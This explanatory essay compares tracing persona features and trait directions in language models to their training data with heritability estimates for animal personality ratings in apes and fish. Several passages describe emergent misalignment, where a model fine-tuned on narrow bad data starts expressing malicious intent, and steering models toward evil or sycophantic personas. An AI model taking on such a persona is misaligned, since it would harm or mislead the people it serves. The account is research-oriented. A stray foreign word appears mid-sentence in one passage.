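# Tracing persona features to training data, compared with heritability in animals

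## Trait ratings, persona features and the question of origin

A trait rating is a score for a characteristic such as dominance or sycophancy. In research on animal personality, the score usually comes from a person who knows the animal. For example, a zoo keeper might fill in a questionnaire and rate a chimpanzee six out of seven for "dominant". In research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the score usually comes from a second model that grades the first model's answers for traits such as malice or flattery.

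Either score could be wrong without anyone noticing. The keeper may be reporting the impression that a large body and a scarred face make on people, and the judge may be reacting to rude words. Primatologists have answered this worry with several kinds of evidence, including evidence that traits are inherited. If relatives resemble one another in rated dominance as much as their shared genes would predict, the ratings seem to track something in the animals. Recent research on language models sounds similar. It shows that certain training data strengthens a model's internal representation of a malicious character, and roughly when in training such representations first appear. Whether this supports the judge's score, as inheritance is supposed to support the keeper's, depends on what makes a score valid and on what "origin" means.

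### How raters and judges arrive at a score

For *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (2017), Weiss, Wilson and colleagues collected ratings of the chimpanzees from 18 field assistants in Tanzania, the most experienced of whom had watched the animals for 35 years. Each of the 24 questionnaire items paired an adjective with a description of behaviour. For instance, "helpful" meant willing to assist, accommodate or cooperate with other chimpanzees. The assistants scored every item from 1 to 7 and were told not to discuss their answers with one another.

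Researchers then combine such items into broader traits, whose names can be misleading. In *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, a later study of the Gombe males, Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023) distinguished the rated trait Dominance from dominance rank. They computed rank from pant-grunts, a call that only the subordinate member of a pair gives. The trait is a wider disposition, and chimpanzees who score high on it strike people as decisive, persistent, bullying and unafraid. The questionnaire has no item about who grunts at whom, so rank can serve as an outside check on the rating.

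The procedure for language models is quicker. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave each model 44 prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader built on GPT-4o then marked the answers against a written rubric. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count by itself. The team also read samples of the high-scoring answers to confirm that most deserved their marks. Other studies use a sliding scale. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score texts from 0 to 100 for how far they expressed an evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous character.

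### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with another rater or at another time. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the characteristic it is named after. Validity requires some reliability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot reflect anything well, but a reliable score may not be valid.

Chimpanzee ratings are moderately reliable, but their reliability depends heavily on how many people rate each animal. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the animals. In a study of 14 chimpanzees, *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees*, the average reliability of an item was 0.38 for a single rater and 0.77 for the mean of all the raters. Raters agreed most about "aggressive" and least about "creative". At Gombe, the reliability of the Dominance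 score was 0.51 when averaged over raters. Weiss and colleagues compare such values with 0.37, the average repeatability of behavioural measures across many species. Repeatability is the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because averaging over raters removes noise that remains in a single behavioural test.

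Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. In *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) studied 150 capuchin monkeys and 49 human raters, using 146 behavioural measurements from 17 situations to cover twenty characteristics. The ratings differed substantially from the observed behaviour, which Uher and Visalberghi attributed to stereotypes and the way people form impressions. They also found that raters understood the same standard item differently. In *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues (2018) view ratings more favourably. They point out that ratings and coded observations of primates produce similar sets of traits, and that studies looking for human projection have found minimal effects. They credit the behavioural descriptions printed beside each adjective. Ratings could identify the right set of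 traits for a species and still misjudge where particular animals fall on them, so the two positions don't fully conflict.

The same doubt applies to judge models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with human readers and found high agreement, then repeated the check with a judge from a different developer. This is good evidence of reliability, but two judge models trained on much the same text may share an idea of what evil sounds like, and the human readers may share it too.

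### Two accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of what it takes to validate a measure of an attribute when no single outside criterion is adequate. Nobody can check a test of anxiety against the anxiety itself, for example. They argued that such an attribute gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other attributes and to things people can observe. Scores are valid to the extent that they behave as the network predicts.

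Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition is then an unlikely interpretation, and anxiety remains a provisional one. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state the degree of validity instead of asking whether a test "is valid".

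Half a century later, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much shorter definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Cronbach and Meehl use the example of the mercury thermometer, which people came to trust gradually. Its readingsتم matched felt warmth, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained the connection. On the causal account, all of this is evidence of validity, but the thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues would therefore have researchers study how the attribute produces the score, and spend less effort on how the attribute correlates with others.

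*The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) describes two ways an instrument can fail on this account. The attribute may be real, with no assurance that it affects the instrument's reading, or it may be unclear whether the attribute exists at all. Measures of animal traits are vulnerable to the second problem. *Aggressiveness as a latent personality trait of domestic dogs* says it is uncertain whether this type of underlying variable is something each animal has or only a pattern in the differences between animals. If it is only a pattern, a score could predict bites very well and still not be a valid measure of anything inside the dog, because no such attribute would exist there.

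The two accounts treat evidence of origin differently. On the account based on a web of relations, a finding about origin is one more relation, and it counts as evidence if the theory of the trait predicted it. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl considered claims that tie psychological constructs to genetics or neuroanatomy "a rather minor" class, but they also held, against the psychologist Anne Anastasi, that analysing the factors which determine a behaviour is an important type of validation. On the causal account, a gene or a batch of training data may produce the attribute, but the second condition concerns the later step from attribute to score. Someone could know in detail how the attribute arose and still be wrong about what the score measures.

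### The evidence behind animal ratings

In practice, primatologists combine several kinds of evidence, including agreement between raters and stability over time. In 1973, seven students and postdoctoral researchers rated 24 Gombe chimpanzees on a different questionnaire from the one the field assistants used 37 years later. The two sets of ratings correlated in ways that fit the meanings of the traits. For example, the old "Trustful" score correlated with the new Agreeableness score and with no other.

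Links to behaviour are more direct evidence of validity. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* cites a check in which chimpanzees that care staff rated as more dominant showed more aggression and display, and less submissive behaviour, in independent records. Among 28 Gombe males, Weiss and colleagues found that those who scored higher on Dominance tended to hold higher rank at every age. This is weaker evidence, because the raters had watched these males gain and lose rank for years, which may have influenced their ratings. The same paper lists physiological evidence, such as a link between Dominance and the proportion of grey matter in one brain region. It also lists developmental evidence that average trait levels change with age, and that some of these changes resemble those in humans.

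Altschul and colleagues followed 538 captive chimpanzees, 187 of which died during the study. Among males, each additional standard deviation of agreeableness was associated with a risk of death about a third lower. The researchers had also expected dominant animals to die younger, but found no such association in either sex. Failed predictions like this are hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl observed, the fault may lie in the measure or in the theory behind the prediction.

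Researchers have also compared chimpanzee ratings with variants of single genes. *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, for example, looks at the gene for a receptor of the hormone vasopressin. More often, researchers estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation in one population that is due to additive genetic differences. Both Weiss and colleagues and Altschul and colleagues list heritability among the reasons to trust ratings. This argument infers the validity of ratings from the origin of the trait, and papers usually make it in half a sentence.

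### Inside a language model

Asking the parallel question about a language model requires knowing how the model is trained. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data, which may be example answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, or tasks with a reward for success. Most developers release only the finished model. The developers of OLMo-3, the model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, also published snapshots from many points in its pretraining, which outsiders can examine.

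While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Each layer adds its output to what it received from the layer below, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many studies find that a characteristic of the text, such as its hostility, corresponds to movement along a particular direction in that space.

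A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a second, simpler network that splits the activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang and colleagues trained one on the middle layer of GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features. Because features come unlabeled, the team supplied names by inspecting the texts that activated a feature most, partly by eye and partly with another model's help. When those texts share a kind of character, such as the morally dubious speakers behind the "toxic persona" feature, the feature is called a persona feature. The label is itself a trait rating and can be wrong in the same ways.

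Steering tests whether a feature or direction affects a model's answers. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations of a running model, or subtracts it, and observes how the answers change. Primatologists have no comparable way to adjust a trait such as dominance in a chimpanzee. Steering comes close to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because it shows that a change inside the model changes the score. But it does not show whether the experimenter has changed the attribute named in the label or a related one, such as a tendency to produce villainous dialogue.

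Much of the interest in persona features comes from emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. To explain why training on code might change a model's answers about money or politics, Wang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to portray.

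### Computing a trait direction

The other common method starts from a named trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models after pretraining, notes that the procedure needs nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii and colleagues carry it out as follows. They write prompts that call for the trait and opposite prompts that suppress it, and let the model respond to both. A judge model scores every response, for whether it expresses the intended character and for whether it makes sense, and the researchers discard those that fall short on either count. For each remaining response they average the activations at one chosen layer over all the words generated. The trait direction, or persona vector, is the difference between the two group means:

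$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the mean activation over responses that show the trait, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ is the mean over responses that do not. Subtracting one mean from the other removes what the two groups have in common, such as grammar and subject matter. What remains should be the trait, plus anything else that differs systematically between the prompts.

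To steer the model, the researchers rescale the direction to a fixed fraction of the typical activation size at that layer and add it to the activations while the model writes. They measure success as the judge's average score with steering minus its average score without. The same judge's scores are therefore used both to select the responses that define the direction and to grade its effect. If the judge scores crude responses as evil, the direction may capture crudeness and the steering test will still appear to succeed.

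### Five senses of "origin"

A persona feature or a trait direction gives researchers something inside the model whose history they can trace. Five different findings can pass for its origin:

- What raises a feature: the fine-tuning data that makes a model activate it more strongly than before.
- Where the feature was first learned: the stage of training, and ideally the texts, from which the model acquired it.
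- What forecasts it: measurements on a dataset, made before any training, that predict how far the trait will shift.
- What explains differences between models: how much of the variation in a trait across models is due to their data, and how much to the pretrained models they started from.
- What passes from model to model: a trait that a student model picks up from a teacher model's output, even where that output never mentions the trait.

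## What heritability measures and what it adds to animal trait ratings

Heritability concerns the differences between individuals in a population, so a heritability estimate can't explain how a particular chimpanzee became bold. This makes it narrower than the everyday word "inherited" suggests. Among the five senses of origin, it comes closest to what explains differences between models.

### Dividing up the variation

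Researchers on Cousin Island in the Seychelles release Seychelles warblers, a small bird species, one at a time into a tent with three artificial trees. They count each bird's hops, flights and visits to trees for five minutes. Edwards, Burke and Dugdale (2017), in *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder*, used these counts to measure exploration. Scores differ between birds, and can also differ between two tests of the same bird.

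Statisticians summarise the spread of such scores as a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent causes add up, so researchers can divide the total variation, $V_P$, into parts:

$$V_P = V_A + V_{PE} + V_R$$

$V_A$, the additive genetic variance, comes from gene variants whose effects add together, whatever other variants the animal carries. A parent passes on half of its variants, so these effects make relatives alike in proportion to how closely related they are.

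$V_{PE}$, the permanent environment variance, covers every other lasting difference between individuals, such as the effects of good nutrition early in life. Despite its name, it also includes genetic effects that depend on particular combinations of variants. The residual variance, $V_R$, covers the rest, such as the effects of hunger or mood on the day and measurement error.

Heritability and repeatability are both shares of the total:

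$$h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{V_A + V_{PE}}{V_P}$$

Edwards and colleagues estimated a repeatability of 0.23 for the warblers' exploration of the tent. They had also considered struggling in a cloth bag as a possible personality trait, but its repeatability was close to zero.

The formulas also show that heritability cannot exceed repeatability when both describe the same data. It can be far lower. *Experimental crossbreeding reveals strain-specific variation in mortality, growth and personality* reports a repeatability of 0.42 and a heritability of 0.06 for freezing behaviour in brown trout.

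A trait can have low heritability even when genes matter substantially, because $h^2$ leaves out the effects of combinations of variants. Adams, King and Weiss, in *The majority of genetic variation in orangutan personality and subjective well-being is nonadditive* (2012), attributed more than half of the genetic variance in zoo orangutans to such combinations.

### From a pedigree to an estimate

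Nobody can observe $V_A$ directly. Researchers infer it from how much relatives resemble each other, usually with a statistical model called an animal model, which includes a genetic term for every individual animal. In its simplest form, the score of animal $i$ on occasion $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + p_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the population mean, $a_i$ is the animal's additive genetic deviation from that mean, $p_i$ is any other lasting deviation, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. Based on the pedigree, the model assumes that the values of $a_i$ for two animals have a correlation of 0.5 if they are full siblings or parent and offspring, 0.25 if they are half-siblings, and 0 if they are unrelated. Software then searches for the value of $V_A$ that best fits the resemblances in the data. The estimate will be high if full siblings have similar scores, half-siblings have somewhat similar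 scores, and unrelated animals are no more similar than expected by chance.

Relatives often share more than genes. They may have the same mother, live in the same group or be rated by the same keepers. Researchers can add terms to the model for these influences, and for sex and age. If they leave out a shared influence that follows family lines, the heritability estimate will wrongly include some of its effect.

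A heritability estimate describes a population under particular conditions. A heritability of 0.24 for dominance does not mean that genes produced 24% of any chimpanzee's dominance. If zoos gave every chimpanzee the same upbringing, $V_{PE}$ would shrink and heritability would rise, even though no genes had changed. In a colony of clones, heritability would be zero, however much their shared genes contributed to their behavior. *The contribution of genetics and early rearing experiences* (2015) gives a real example, in which personality scores were largely independent of relatedness among chimpanzees reared in nurseries, whereas emotional dimensions were significantly heritable among those reared by their mothers.

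A heritability estimate also depends on how researchers construct the trait score. *Genetic characterization of dog personality traits* compared two ways of grouping questionnaire items into traits. Corresponding traits in the two sets had different heritabilities, which suggests that the grouping can affect the estimate.

### Heritability in chimpanzees

The six traits used in most chimpanzee studies come from *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997). Weiss later recalled that keepers, volunteers and researchers rated 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives for that study. Five of the resulting traits resembled the main dimensions of human personality, and the sixth was Dominance.

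Weiss, King and Figueredo (2000), in *The heritability of personality factors in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, estimated how heritable these traits were by comparing every possible pair of chimpanzees, rather than by using an animal model. They squared the difference between the two scores in each pair, then tested whether it was smaller for closer relatives and whether it depended on the pair living in the same zoo. Only Dominance was significantly heritable, with an estimate of 0.63. Living in the same zoo accounted for a negligible share of the variation in all six traits. Weiss (2002), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to dominance and subjective well-being in chimpanzees*, again found negligible zoo effects.

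The small zoo effect matters because relatives in captivity often live together. If chimpanzees in the same zoo had resembled each other regardless of kinship, shared surroundings or a generous set of raters might have explained the apparent genetic effect. But the zoo effect could also be small because keepers who know only one group rate its members against each other, which would hide real differences between groups.

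In *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype* (2016), Wilson, Weiss and colleagues fitted animal models to ratings of 129 chimpanzees, 110 in Japan and 19 in Guinea. They mainly studied a gene variant whose links to personality have differed between studies, but they also used the models to estimate heritability. The estimates for the six traits and three broader dimensions ranged from 0.13 for Neuroticism to 0.44 for Extraversion, with a median of 0.24. Those for Dominance were between 0.21 and 0.24, roughly a third of the figure from 2000. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to statistical methods, since the earlier method relied on ordinary regression and the Bayesian animal model performs better in small samples.

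None of the reported 95% credible intervals for heritability included zero. A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model's starting assumptions. These intervals would stay above zero even for a trait that wasn't heritable at all, because a variance cannot be negative and the starting assumption in these models (an inverse-gamma distribution) gives no probability to a variance of exactly zero. The width of the intervals is more informative. For Dominance, in the model without sex, the interval ran from 0.04 to 0.44, so the true value could be trivial or substantial.

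The pedigree was also incomplete, since Wilson and colleagues knew both parents of only 68 animals and neither parent of any of the chimpanzees in Guinea. A single group of people rated the 77 chimpanzees that lived in one sanctuary, while 33 lived in ten other institutions that each had their own raters. The heritability models included no term for the institution. If some raters gave high scores and the animals in their care were related, the raters' habits could have appeared as genetic resemblance in the results.

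### Rated and observed traits in bonobos

*Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a* (Staes, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports both ratings and recorded behaviour, so the two could be compared. People who knew the animals, mostly zookeepers, rated 154 bonobos. For 46 bonobos in six European zoos, observers also logged more than 1,600 hours of behaviour and ran experiments. They showed the groups a leopard and a snake, offered them pasta dyed blue, and set up puzzles that held food. The researchers kept only the behaviours in which individuals differed consistently over two years, and derived four traits from them.

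They estimated heritability with two models. The simple one contained only the genetic term. The fuller one added the bonobo's group, mother's identity, sex and age where these made a difference. For the observed traits, they also tested dominance rank.

| Trait | Source of score | Simple model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Assertiveness | Rating | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | Rating | 0.21 | 0.13 |
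| Openness | Rating | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Attentiveness | Rating | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | Rating | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | Rating | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Sociability | Observation | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Openness | Observation | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Boldness | Observation | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Activity | Observation | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Every estimate fell, and eight of the ten fell by more than half. The drop was largest for observed Sociability, which mostly reflects grooming and having neighbours nearby. A bonobo's opportunities for either depend on its companions. In the fuller model, the group accounted for about three times as much variation as additive genetic differences did. Staes and colleagues conclude that the simple models overestimated the genetic share.

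This makes the chimpanzee figures less certain. Wilson and colleagues' estimates are similar to the simple estimates for rated bonobos, and they came from models that also had no terms for group or mother. The chimpanzee estimates might also fall if those terms were added, although the negligible zoo effects in the older studies are evidence against this.

Staes and colleagues also compared ratings with observations in 44 bonobos that had both. Rated and observed Openness correlated at 0.52, which is fairly high for such different methods. But observed Sociability correlated at only 0.14 with rated Agreeableness, a trait whose items include "friendly" and "sociable", and at 0.18 with rated Extraversion. Scores with similar names can each be somewhat heritable and still be only weakly correlated.

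### Two averages across species

Results from other species help put the ape figures in perspective, as long as the reader knows what the figures are shares of. Moreno García, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Search for Grazing Personalities*, describe a meta-analysis by van Oers and Sinn that combined 209 heritability estimates from 14 groups of animals. The average was 0.26 overall, 0.36 in wild populations and 0.24 in domesticated ones. These are ordinary heritabilities, which are shares of all the variation in the behaviour.

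Another commonly cited figure is 52%, from Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih (2015), in *The contribution of additive genetic variation to personality variation*. They wanted to know how much of the *lasting* difference between individuals is additive genetic. To find out, they divided heritability by repeatability, which removes the residual variance:

$$\frac{h^2}{R} = \frac{V_A}{V_A + V_{PE}}$$

Calculating the genetic share of lasting differences between individuals requires heritability and repeatability estimates from the same data. Only 12 of 306 articles reported both, and after exclusions Dochtermann and colleagues had 70 pairs of estimates from 10 studies. Repeatability averaged 0.29, meaning that about 29% of the variation in behaviour came from lasting differences between individuals. Heritability averaged 0.14, so additive genetic differences accounted for about 14 of those 29 percentage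 points, or 48%. The published estimate of 52% comes from a model that accounts for several estimates coming from the same study, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 70%.

Moreno García and colleagues write at one point that 52% of the *phenotypic* variation in behaviour was additive genetic, although they also give the heritability of 0.14. Phenotypic variation means all the variation in behaviour, so the statement makes genes look almost four times as important as they were in these data. Edwards and colleagues report the results of both meta-analyses correctly.

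Even the correct figure of 52% needs some caution. Dochtermann and colleagues removed 23 pairs in which heritability came out higher than repeatability, judging that these were probably estimation errors. That is sensible for any single pair, but errors in the other direction stayed in, so the average may be somewhat too low. They also warn that when different people record different individuals, differences between observers can be mistaken for differences between animals. In studies based on ratings, different people often score different animals.

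### Why heritability might support a rating

The argument from heritability to valid ratings seems to be that rater errors have no reason to follow kinship. If dominance ratings reflected only the raters' quirks, such as one keeper's dislike of a certain male or another's habit of confusing two females, those errors would end up in the residual variance and push heritability towards zero. Error alone could produce high heritability only if raters made similar errors about relatives, and more similar ones about full siblings than about half-siblings. Raters who do not know the pedigree can't easily do that, so highly heritable scores must depend on something about the animals that runs in families.

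Evidence of heritability supports trait ratings more strongly than agreement between raters does. Keepers at one zoo may agree about a chimpanzee because they have all heard the same stories about him, but those stories would not normally affect how strangers rate his daughter at another zoo.

The argument has some force on either account of validity. Weiss and colleagues begin their 2023 study of the Gombe males by describing personality traits as heritable, stable differences within a species. For Cronbach and Meehl, a score with no heritability would therefore be a problem for the measure or for the theory. On the causal account, heritability is evidence that some attribute of the animals affects the score, but it doesn't show which one.

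The argument also depends on raters not knowing the pedigree, which is doubtful in zoos. Staes and colleagues kept the results of genetic tests from the people who scored the bonobos, but a keeper can usually tell who an infant's mother is without a test. A keeper who thinks of a young female as "just like her mother" could create some of the resemblance that the model later counts as genetic. The mother term in the fuller bonobo model partly protects against this, because it separates out what a mother's offspring have in common, whatever the reason.

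Fathers are usually harder to identify than mothers. About 40% of young Seychelles warblers have a father from outside the territory where they hatch, and Edwards and colleagues used DNA to establish parentage. A study of ratings would make a much better case for their validity if it found that animals resembled fathers the raters could not have identified.

### The problem of body size

Even raters who know nothing about kinship could produce a heritable score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose keepers unknowingly tend to score large chimpanzees as dominant, and size is partly inherited. Large parents will tend to have large offspring, which will also get high scores. The rating will then be heritable even if size is unrelated to actual dominance.

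A little algebra shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a rating depends on body size and otherwise only on noise unrelated to genes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the rating and size. The share of the rating's variation that comes from size is then $r^2$, and a fraction of that share equal to the heritability of size is additive genetic:

$$h^2_{\text{rating}} = r^2 \times h^2_{\text{size}}$$

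If body size accounted for half of the variation in ratings and had a heritability of 0.5, the rating's heritability would be 0.25. These inputs are hypothetical, but the result is close to what Wilson and colleagues reported for Dominance. A real estimate near 0.25 could therefore come from a valid rating or from keepers rating larger animals as more dominant.

Other common checks would not expose the mistake. Different keepers would agree, because they can all see which chimpanzee is bigger. Scores would be stable over years, because the relative sizes of adults don't change much. The rating might even predict which chimpanzee wins fights.

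Whether size is heritable enough to matter depends on the population and the measurement. *Heritability and genetic correlations of personality, life history and morphology* found heritabilities of about 0.2 for two behavioural traits in grey mouse lemurs. One of two body measurements was more heritable, while the other showed no significant additive genetic variance. A healthy coat or a heavy brow could influence raters in the same way as size. Weiss's dissertation found that Dominance and well-being in chimpanzees were correlated almost entirely because of shared genes. He interprets this as a sign of a common temperament, but people also have to judge a chimpanzee's well-being, and an inherited look of good health might raise both scores.

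The usual reply is to control for the confound. If researchers weigh the animals and include body mass in the model, they can see how much heritability remains among animals of equal size. Edwards and colleagues included body mass, age and sex, and found that body mass had no effect on how the warblers explored a strange object. Wilson and colleagues controlled for sex in chimpanzees, which accounts for any average size difference between the sexes but not for size differences among males or among females. Males scored almost half a standard deviation higher on Dominance than females, but adjusting for sex lowered the trait's heritability only from 0.24 to 0.21.

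Controlling for size can also remove real differences in dominance. A large chimpanzee may win more of its early contests and become bolder as a result. Size would then be one of the causes of dominance, and a lower heritability after the adjustment would not prove that the raters had mistaken size for dominance.

For that reason, the reply also needs evidence about behaviour from records that the raters did not make. The Gombe study comes close to providing it. Besides linking rated Dominance to rank, Weiss and colleagues found that males with higher Dominance scores fathered more offspring, even after allowing for each male's rank at the time. Genetic data identified the fathers, so the raters' knowledge of who outranked whom is less likely to explain this result. However, larger males might father more offspring because of their size alone.

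Comparing chimpanzees of similar size would separate the two explanations. If those with higher ratings still received more submissive calls, that would show that raters were picking up something about dominance beyond size. Wilson and colleagues and Staes and colleagues did not include body size in their models, so we can't tell from their heritabilities whether it accounts for part of what the raters scored.

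## Developmental evidence and the limits of heritability

A trait can be stable and real with very little heritability. In *Experimental crossbreeding reveals strain-specific variation in mortality, growth and personality*, researchers in Finland let young brown trout swim out of a start box into an arena with a mirror at the far end. They tested each fish twice and condensed the measurements into two traits, exploration and freezing. Exploration reflects how quickly a fish left the box and reached the mirror, and freezing reflects how often and for how long it stopped moving.

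| Share of all variation (± standard error) | Exploration | Freezing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeatability | 0.199 ± 0.064 | 0.418 ± 0.053 |
| Heritability | 0.100 ± 0.065 | 0.064 ± 0.060 |
| Permanent environment effect | 0.098 ± 0.074 | 0.354 ± 0.071 |

Additive genetic differences account for about half of the lasting differences between fish in exploration (0.100 / 0.199) and about 15% in freezing (0.064 / 0.418). Freezing is the more stable trait, so a fish's freezing score better predicts how it will behave next time, but freezing is apparently less heritable. Anyone who used heritability to decide which trait was real would therefore choose exploration.

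The contrast between half and 15% is uncertain because the study included few families. Given the standard error, the heritability of freezing could be anywhere from zero to 0.18, and 0.18 would be over 40% of the lasting differences. An earlier experiment on another Finnish strain found freezing to be more heritable than boldness. The permanent environment effect on freezing is much better established, at about five times its standard error.

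Part of that effect may still be genetic, since the term includes non-additive genetic effects, which the trout experiment can't separate from early experience or chance differences in development.

### Lasting differences between clones

Studying clones removes both kinds of genetic difference. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are genetic copies of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, assigned newborn mollies from each brood to three groups. One group lived alone from birth, and the other two lived with siblings for 7 or 28 days and then alone. At seven weeks, the researchers filmed each fish four times in an empty round tank and used software to measure how far it swam in five minutes.

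Bierbach and colleagues expected the isolated fish to behave much alike, since they had the same genes and almost the same surroundings. Instead, the repeatability of their activity was 0.35, close to the average for behavioural measures across many species. Repeatability was also 0.35 for fish that had a week of company, and 0.29 for those that had four weeks, so there was no sign that company had made the fish more distinct. The intervals around these figures are wide (0.13 to 0.52 for the isolated fish), so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

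In *Author Correction* (2026), the same researchers reported that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. The corrected analysis shows that smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results did not change.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) later studied when the differences begin. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, they put 26 newborn mollies in separate tanks and photographed them every three seconds during daylight for ten weeks. On the first day of life, the repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already 0.65. The differences then grew, and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. Neither the mother's identity nor body size explained the differences.

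Laskowski and colleagues suspect influences before birth, such as chance events in development, chemical changes to the DNA, or what the mother passed to the embryo. But they can't rule out small differences in what the fish experienced between birth and the move to their tanks. The differences extend beyond swimming. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) found in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* that cloned mollies differ consistently in the size of their broods and offspring.

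The heritability of activity is zero here, as in any colony of clones. If an aquarium keeper rated the clones for activity and the ratings matched the distances they swam, the ratings would be valid even though their heritability was zero. Low heritability is therefore poor evidence against a rating. A result like this is a problem for any theory that requires every personality trait to be heritable. *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* (Prentice, Houslay and Wilson, 2022) uses a broader definition of personality as any consistent difference in behaviour between individuals, produced by genetic and lasting environmental effects together.

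### What developmental evidence adds

Developmental evidence links a trait to what happened as the animal grew up. It can come from records of early experience, experiments that change how young animals are reared, or chemical marks that experience may leave on genes. Experiments are the most useful for validating a rating, because researchers manipulate a cause and check for a predicted effect.

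In an ideal experiment, researchers would randomly assign young animals to two kinds of upbringing, after writing down which traits they expected to change and which they expected to stay the same. Years later, people who didn't know the assignments would rate the adults. If the ratings of fearfulness rose as predicted and the ratings of sociability did not, it would be hard to attribute the result to the raters' habits. In a heritability study, researchers only observe resemblances that already exist. Changing an animal's upbringing is also the closest that animal research comes to fine-tuning a model on data chosen for the purpose.

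Body size could confound even this experiment. A deprived upbringing might leave animals small, and raters might mistake small animals for fearful ones, so this experiment would also need independent records of behaviour.

Researchers studying chimpanzees usually have to work with whatever upbringing the animals had. In *The Role of Serotonergic Gene Methylation in Regulating Anxiety-Related Personality Traits*, Staes, Guevara and colleagues (2022) studied 49 chimpanzees at a research centre in Texas. Seventeen staff members had rated the chimpanzees on 41 items. The researchers used blood samples to measure DNA methylation at 48 sites in two genes that help control serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in anxiety and mood. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which can increase or decrease a gene's activity without changing its sequence.

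Methylation at nine of the 48 sites was associated with at least one of four rated traits: Dominance, Agreeableness, Openness and Reactivity (roughly, being unpredictable and easily provoked). Staes and colleagues had expected effects mainly on Dominance, Reactivity and Extraversion. They found associations with the first two but not with Extraversion, and Agreeableness, which was not among the three, was linked to the most sites.

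They then compared 34 chimpanzees raised by their mothers with 13 raised by people in a nursery. Stress early in life raises methylation of these genes in other species, so they predicted higher levels in the nursery group. Only one of the nine sites differed, and there the mother-reared animals had the higher level.

This is weak support for the ratings. The study did not assign chimpanzees to nursery rearing, and only 13 were nursery-reared. The samples came from blood, although the theory concerns the brain, and they were taken about two years apart from the ratings on average. The associations also disappeared when the researchers combined the sites into a few summary scores, as some other studies do. Even if the nine associations are real, their direction is uncertain, because years of being dominant or nervous might alter methylation. The study does suggest a possible route from experience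 to behaviour, which a heritability estimate does not.

### One gene in great tits

Researchers have also looked for causes in particular genes. One candidate is *DRD4*, the gene for a receptor of dopamine, another chemical messenger in the brain. Some studies had linked its variants to novelty seeking in people. Fidler, van Oers and colleagues (2007), in *Drd4 gene polymorphisms are associated with personality variation in a passerine bird*, looked for a similar link in the great tit, a common European songbird.

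Researchers scored hand-reared birds from 0 to 20 for exploration. Half of the points depended on how quickly a bird visited artificial trees in an unfamiliar room, and half on how closely it approached two strange objects in its cage. Some of the birds came from two lines bred for slow or fast exploration over four generations. The slow birds averaged 0.81 and the fast birds 14.55.

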